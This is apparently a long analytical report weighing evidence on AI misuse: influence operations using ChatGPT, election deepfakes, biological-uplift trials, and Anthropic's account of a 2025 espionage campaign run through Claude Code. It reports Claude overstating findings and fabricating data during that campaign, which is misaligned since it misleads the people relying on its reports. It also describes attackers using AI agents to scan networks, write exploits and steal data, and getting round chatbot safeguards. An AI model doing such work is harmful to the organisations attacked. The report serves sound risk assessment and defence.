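The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they hired local people, who wrote much of what the centre published and apparently had no idea who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts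 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never before disrupted a campaign at that level. Earlier in 2026, it had put a Chinese campaign against the company itself in Category 1 because most of the posts got little or no response. The scale rates the whole operation, not just AI's contribution, and the most effective parts of the Category 5 campaign seem to have been paying people and using a plausible name.

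The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports nearly 100 articles under their names, and Antoniuk puts the number of outlets that ran them at about a dozen. The operators also posted many AI-written comments on social media, which drew little attention. This is nearly a controlled comparison, since the same people had the same model in both cases and did better where real editors gave them an audience.

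Both cases support the sceptics' argument about distribution, but they also show its limits. If a model helps a foreign operator write an article good enough for an editor to accept, it has also helped with distribution, because the article's content is what got it published.

The US midterm elections followed on 3 November. No count comparable to those of 2024 seems to have appeared by early December, so any verdict on AI's part in them would be a guess. In April, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) had described a campaign season full of fakes, but it gave an early impression rather than a count. One of the best measures from 2024 was AI's share of fact-checked misinformation, but nobody can calculate it in the same way for the United States, because Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme there.

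### What the forecasts cost

The clearest harm is in legislation. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 US states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of which passed them in 2024. Almost all of these laws protect candidates and campaigns but don't cover fakes about the voting process, such as a false announcement that a polling station has closed, which could stop people from voting whatever their opinions. California's law did cover them, but a federal judge put it on hold over free speech concerns. Laws that apply only to AI also don't cover cheap fakes, which are made without AI and outnumbered AI fakes seven to one.

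The alarm also hurt at least one person. During the 2024 British election, people accused a Reform UK candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating the conditions in which such rumours spread. Nobody has measured the forecasts' effect on trust in elections generally, and *Don't Panic Yet* presents a loss of trust only as a possibility.

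It is harder to tell whether a quiet 2024 made people discount later warnings. *Don't Panic Yet* does argue that the reasons the worst predictions failed should make readers sceptical of claims that AI will upend elections in future. That scepticism is reasonable for fake images but much less so for persuasive chatbots, which hardly featured in the 2024 counts. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, kept looking for threats, and in November 2025 it described newer ones, including attempts to reduce turnout and to feed false material to chatbots.

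Platforms show signs of making less effort. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect that platforms should renew the election commitments they made in 2024, which suggests that those commitments had lapsed. But Meta described the end of its fact-checking as a return to free expression, and the decision followed an election won by a party that had long accused it of censorship. Meta might have made the same decision even if deepfakes had been widespread in 2024.

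## Biological weapons: early warnings, null results and later tests

The 2024 elections tested forecasts of mass AI disinformation. Forecasts about biological weapons have to be tested without waiting for an attack, so the evidence comes from written tests of the models and from experiments that compare volunteers with and without AI as they plan an attack on paper or do harmless laboratory work.

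In 2023 several researchers and company leaders warned that chatbots could help people with no scientific training start a pandemic. The best-known evidence was a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students asked chatbots about the subject and got relevant answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the US Senate of the danger. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called fears of AI catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

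The main criticism of the exercise was that it had no comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the studies in this field, records no controlled estimate of uplift for it. Students with only a search engine might have found the same material. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) makes the same point about the other early work, including the company's own tests of GPT-4. Those tests had shown that models would share such information, but not that they made it easier to find than it already was on the internet.

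The warnings affected policy anyway. On 30 October 2023, before anyone had published a controlled trial, President Biden ordered companies with the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons.

### The trials of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organization, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and each wrote a plan. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

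Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. So these chatbots probably didn't turn poor plans into good ones, but they could have helped a little. No plan in either group scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

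Results from three extra teams show how much the scores depended on the people. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last of the 15, despite having AI. A team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards came first, but the researchers credited its success to careful reading of scientific papers. Only four experts scored that team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. One of the two chatbots refused many questions, so the trial partly measured that chatbot's safeguards.

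OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers out of ten.

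With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for making many comparisons, some of which can look significant by chance. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. It also argued that the usual statistical standards are a poor fit for this subject because they guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger could do far more harm.

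### What a null result can support

Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, but a null result does not prove that there is no effect. If 10% of people can do a task without AI and 20% can do it with AI, the usual statistical test with 25 people in each group would miss the difference more than 80% of the time.

Both trials were inconclusive, but others then retold the results in stronger terms, playing down AI capability in one case and playing it up in the other. OpenAI wrote that the RAND team had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time". Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that worked with OpenAI on later tests, wrote that GPT-4 had "provided a mild uplift". OpenAI had written "at most a mild uplift" and warned that the effect was not large enough to be conclusive.

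Mouton and colleagues at RAND also claimed more than their trial of 12 teams could establish when they concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' abilities. They did write that they had not measured how far beyond, and they advised continued monitoring. A reader in 2024 could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a large benefit from the chatbots of 2023, but neither trial could support the claim that "AI provides no uplift", which covers all models, including ones that did not exist yet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, described the existing studies as nascent, often speculative or limited in their methods, and that description fits the evidence on both sides.

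### Models overtake virologists on a written test

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge with 279 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues.

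METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions from their own specialties. The 94% is o3's ranking against the virologists, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Such questions are hard even for experts. On a related test about dangerous pathogens, the human expert baseline is 31%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for Beam, a model from November 2026.

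For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched one by April 2025, before the institute published the survey.

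The institute also asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts were imagining a model that was still far off and probably more capable in other respects too, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily apply to o3, which matched the top team in April 2025. Months after that result, the institute surveyed a different group of forecasters, and their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the second survey suggests that forecasters did not treat the test score as evidence of a fivefold increase in risk.

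### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's own trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and their plans had far fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out materials, practical skill and persistence. The difference in scores therefore does not measure how much more likely someone with Claude would be to carry out an attack.

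The company had also run a laboratory experiment in 2024, with eight people doing basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, which suggested that inexperience might be a weaker barrier than many people assumed.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They included filters that check questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons-related information, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, but it applied them because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

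A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced similar steps. The company expected its coming models to reach the "High" threshold, which for biology means giving meaningful help to novices with basic training. It trained its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public and set up monitoring to block risky answers. OpenAI still classed o3 as below "High" even though o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists, so the company evidently did not consider a good test score enough for that rating. It admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

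### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effect on biology, ran the largest test so far from June to August 2025, partly funded by an industry body of AI companies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that stood in for making a virus.

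Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute before the results came out had also expected far more successes.

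| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had thus erred in both directions within about a year. They underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. After 65 of the forecasters saw the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

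The AI group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The estimate is compatible with a modest benefit from mid-2025 models but makes a very large one unlikely.

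### How high scores and weak results can both be true

In a written test, the model gets a precise question from an expert who knows which details matter, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found evidence of this gap even on tasks done entirely at a computer. Among their 57 novices, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

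People can also fail at the bench when their instructions are correct. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what the work should look like. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful on the one task where the researchers could test this.

AI seemed to help most with a task that 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. On another core task, only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. Because the main outcome required success at every core task, help with the easier one made little difference to the number of people who completed them all.

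*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, challenges the common reading of the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. The original researchers had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for the task that 12 completed. But many had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that only 29 finally used a combination and method that could have worked. That raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

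Some failures therefore came from a decision that needed no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. The 41% may overstate beginners' practical ability, since the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had also found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the AI may have failed to help participants more than it misled them. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, the weak result of 2025 was partly due to the limits of older models.

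Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, take the argument further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026). They distinguish basic laboratory skills, which they say people can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They think defenders rely too much on basic skills being hard to learn. Active Site's trial supports them on the task most participants could do. But about 95% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with all materials supplied, which counts against them.

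As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The forecasters who had seen the first result expected about 7% of a group using AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Other recent evidence is mixed. In October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found models better at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a whole design task.

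Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September Anthropic described five worrying cases in which scientists had used Claude for research. Trials with novices reveal little about such scientists, who already have the training and perhaps the laboratory. METR expects that testing how much AI helps experts will be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

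### Precaution and the objection to it

OpenAI argues for acting early, saying it is not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". Proof also takes a long time to gather. Active Site's trial occupied four people for over a year, and companies launched four leading models during the study. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, adds that filters take months to build, so a company that starts after a bad result will be unprotected until they are ready. A company can tighten filters later only on models it runs itself, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

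The possible benefit of safeguards looks large even if the dangerous capability is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent an expected 850 deaths per year (0.0085 × 100,000). If the imagined capability had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the safeguards would still prevent an expected 85.

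Sceptics can reply that this calculation would justify almost anything. The estimates are guesses, and they vary widely. In the later survey, the middle half of forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Part of the benefit comes from screening DNA orders, which would also stop an attacker who had never used AI. Safeguards also have drawbacks, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's. And a company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger has set a standard that hardly any affordable trial could meet. On this view, the 2023 exercise without a control group and the 2025 safeguards follow the same pattern, in which people make rules in response to an alarming possibility and never let evidence change them.

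The objection is strong against the 2023 claims but weaker against the 2025 safeguards. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Opus 4 could make a novice dangerous, which matched the evidence. It also said it might relax the protections if further tests showed the model was below its threshold. Active Site's result doesn't refute that position, but it is a reason to lower the estimated risk from models of that generation.

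METR proposes running trials about twice a year and wants companies to consider in advance which results would make safeguards urgent. Companies could also name the results that would let them loosen safeguards, which would answer much of the sceptics' complaint. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's cost estimate for one of the leading written biology tests.

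## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Within days, well-known security researchers were calling the announcement marketing. Almost everything known about AI's part in the attack comes from Anthropic, and nobody could compare the attackers with a similar group working without AI, as the biology trials did with their participants.

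### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* puts the number at four.

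The attackers built software that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an agent. After an operator entered a target, Claude scanned its network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

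Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude produced passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The summary itself overstated the attack's speed. It first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower.

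### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic described the figure of about 80 to 90% in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", and in the summary a share of "the campaign". In December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing that Claude had automated that share of the campaign's "tasks". Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or explain where one ended and the next began. It inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity.

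The figure doesn't seem to be a share of time. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. In the other, copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the person's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the person's share of the total time is about 3 to 5%.

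The figure also doesn't measure difficulty. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's description of the human share covers launching attacks and approving key steps, so it apparently leaves out building the software. Counting steps also gives scanning a server the same weight as deciding which government to spy on.

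Klein and Graham both estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of about ten. That would follow from automating 90% of the tasks only if every task had taken people equally long:

work per operator = 1 ÷ share of the old labour that people still do

If the tasks left to humans used to take 10% of a team's time, each operator can now do ten times as much. But if they were slow tasks, such as planning and judging results, that used to take 40% of the time, each operator can do only 2.5 times as much. Checking for invented results would reduce the gain further.

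The percentage doesn't measure uplift, because some of the automated work didn't need Claude. Network scanners ran without people long before language models existed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

Others overstated the figure when they repeated it. Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the national cyber director that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement", which leaves out the people approving its steps. Transformer wrote that 80 to 90% "of the attacks were automated", though the figure described the share of work in each attack. After the December hearing, Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, repeated the "thousands of requests per second" that Anthropic had withdrawn a month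 earlier. He also wrote of "approximately 30 US targets", though the targets were foreign governments and global companies.

Anthropic had encouraged such readings by calling the campaign a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The full title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the published evidence better.

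### The accusation of a political motive

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The dispute followed Senator Chris Murphy's call for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Anthropic did use the case to support policies it favoured. Graham told Congress that the campaign showed why the United States should keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But LeCun had an interest too, because his employer had released its own models openly. Neither interest is evidence of what happened in September 2025. Other critics said that the report lacked technical indicators, that the attackers' tools were not new, and that models could not do what Anthropic described. These charges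 can be checked against later evidence.

### Missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the 80% ransomware paper, wrote that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". Indicators of compromise are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let defenders check whether an attacker has been in their network. The Stack quoted a hacker known as djnn, who listed what such reports usually contain and found none of it in Anthropic's. The Stack also pointed to a report from the security company Volexity a month earlier that did include indicators. That report covered another suspected Chinese group using language models.

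The critics were right about this. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it. This private sharing helps a large technology company but not a hospital without such an agreement.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several newer cases. One, a Russian espionage operation, used a method that Microsoft had independently described in July. The 2025 campaign has had no comparable outside check, and no victim seems to have confirmed it publicly.

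Beaumont took the missing indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not want anyone to check its claims. That is possible, but companies also withhold indicators to protect victims or investigations. The omission made the report less useful and harder to verify, but it did not make the attack less likely to have happened.

Critics also doubted that the attackers were Chinese. A researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. As evidence that the attackers were Chinese, Klein and Graham cited technical evidence, the choice of targets, and operators who kept Chinese office hours and holidays. Office hours are easy to fake, and Klein said he could not disclose everything. The attackers' identity matters for deciding who might attack a particular organization, but much less for judging what an attacker can do with AI.

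### Familiar tools

In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Beaumont says, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." Anthropic had similarly reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use. Graham later testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

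The main disagreement was over what this implied. Beaumont argued in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that existing detections would probably catch such tools, so the "operational impact should likely be zero". Ars Technica compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that was useful but, in its view, didn't make attacks much more severe. It also questioned how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded.

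Four intrusions in 30 attempts is a success rate of 13%. Nobody has published a rate for human teams attacking similar targets, so there is no basis for calling it low. If ten hackers used to attack 30 organizations between them, and each can now attack 30 alone, their intrusions would rise from four to 40 at the same success rate, without any new tools. A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate, for the reasons above, but even a 2.5-fold gain would mean ten intrusions. The four organizations that the attackers got into had evidently not stopped these familiar tools in time.

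By September 2026, "nothing new" also no longer described attackers who used AI. Google had reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, and Anthropic's new cases included previously unknown flaws. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used an automated workflow to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites. The Russian group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so defenders could no longer assume that an existing detection would keep working.

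### Whether a model could do it

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic had claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, not that it was right 90% of the time, and had said that some of the work was wrong.

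Tentler also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic published none, but Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* later analysed 200 session logs from a different attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers, in March and April 2026. He typed what he wanted in Russian, and the agent set up and ran a server that controlled infected computers, fixing most of the errors itself.

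The logs are strong evidence that a criminal can delegate technical work to a model, though the operation involved only eight infected computers at a dental clinic. The six minutes in the title are how long the agent took to get a replacement server running. The computers were already infected, so nobody compromised anything in those six minutes. When the criminal came back from a break an hour and a half later, none of the computers had connected to the new server. All eight had reconnected two hours and 40 minutes after he started.

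The agent also failed to complete some tasks. It lost track of an attempt to enter a company's network with stolen passwords because the session had grown too long, and it refused to build a self-spreading program. Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could have written the server's code within a day, so the uplift on that task was modest for a skilled criminal.

Trend Micro calculated that the criminal wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the AI 89%. Chatbots usually write far more than their users, so these shares are a poor measure of who did the work. Trend Micro also says the AI produced twelve times as many words as the criminal, but 89 divided by 11 is about eight, so the two figures can't measure the same thing.

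A case from Mexico is closer to the 2025 campaign in scale and date. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* relays the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli company that discovered the attack independently. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that one person got into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The hacker typed 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands, or about one prompt for every five commands. That is far more supervision than Anthropic described in the 2025 campaign.

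| Case | AI's share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign (Anthropic) | 80–90% | Tasks, inferred from patterns of activity |
| Mexican government (Gambit Security) | About 75% | Remote commands sent to government computers |
| Dental clinic botnet (Trend Micro) | 89% | Text in the session logs |

The percentages look similar, but they can't show which attack was the most autonomous because each one counts something different.

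In May 2026 Trend Micro also described two groups that had separately used AI agents to attack governments and financial organizations in Latin America, from first entry to data theft. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

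Most of this evidence concerns newer models, so it can't prove what Claude did in September 2025. But the Mexican attack began within about seven weeks of Tentler's remark, so his claim that models could not do such work was wrong almost as soon as he made it. Anthropic's general account is now easy to believe, though the company's percentage is still unverified.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

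One campaign can't show how common such attacks are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who all work for Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

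The score adds up three things: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The expected-loss formula multiplies its terms, but Guru and colleagues added theirs so that a user who had built working malware would get a high score even if no victim was known. They state that the scores don't predict whether attacks will succeed. A company therefore can't treat a rise in the scores as a rise in its own risk.

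The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was making sophisticated operations easier, but they acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that Anthropic bans 200 riskier accounts and 400 low-risk ones in the first half of the year, which makes the riskier share 33%. In the second half, its filters stop most low-risk users before they leave a detailed record, so only 157 of them enter the study. The riskier share rises to 56%, even though the number of riskier accounts is still 200.

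The way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts also limits the study. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably overrepresents busier attackers. Attackers who escaped detection or used another company's model are missing, and they may be the most skilled. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI to defenders and the study concludes that defenders need AI. But evidence that criminals use its product is embarrassing for the company. Verizon's 2026 breach report is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied it with 11 months of the same data.

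The study also contains evidence for the sceptics. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Most attackers in the study used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it to run them inside a network as GTG-1002 had.

GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts matched that number, and Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how it linked the techniques into one automated operation. This plausibly answers the criticism that the tools were familiar, but the score isn't independent evidence that the campaign was exceptional, because Anthropic had already decided that it was when it designed the score.

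In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the campaign's method had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", but that the cases in the report "aren't typical misuse". Both can be true, because some spies, criminals and activists can use a method while most members of each group don't.

### What defenders could have done with the report

Without indicators, a security team could not search its records for GTG-1002, but it could have tested its alarms against the behaviour the report described inside a network. For example, it could have checked whether anyone would notice one stolen password being tried on dozens of internal services within minutes, a new administrator account appearing, or somebody copying a whole table of users. SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, written the day after the announcement, noted that outside confirmation was missing but still advised companies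 to add such attacks to their threat models and to check whether they could detect automated scanning and password testing.

The report's timings were useful too. If copying and sorting a database takes two to six hours, a team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop it. The operators mostly worked from nine to six. If those hours were in Chinese time, they were 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York in September.

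In an alarmed commentary, Lee wrote that the targets' security teams never saw the early stages because these happened inside Anthropic's systems. That may be true of writing an exploit, but scanning a company's network sends traffic to that network, where the company can detect it. A defender who believed Lee might have stopped looking for scans, which are a useful early warning.

A company that accepted Beaumont's "zero" would not have changed its estimates of how often and how fast attackers would come. For many companies, that mistake probably did little harm. Daniel Card, a security professional who called the report "marketing guff", complained that most organizations still had weak passwords and unpatched servers. Fixing those would have helped against both GTG-1002 and ordinary criminals.

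Dismissing the 2025 report was riskier for organizations that relied on attackers being slow, or on being too small to interest a skilled team. If one operator can do the work of several, smaller targets become worth attacking. In one criminal case Anthropic reported in September 2026, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that had started preparing in November 2025 would have had months to practise responding at that speed. Nobody has shown that any later victim had read the 2025 report and dismissed it.

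## Claude Mythos Preview and the argument over its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws with almost no human help, and that it would not release the model to the public. Other organizations could still use the model, so this claim was easier to test than Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, most of which nobody outside the company could check.

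According to Schneier (2026) in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, about 50 organizations got access to the model, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Under Project Glasswing, they would use it to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI was largely guessing about misuse when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Anthropic published a long technical account of what it had measured.

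### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "please find a security flaw". They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and wrote a report.

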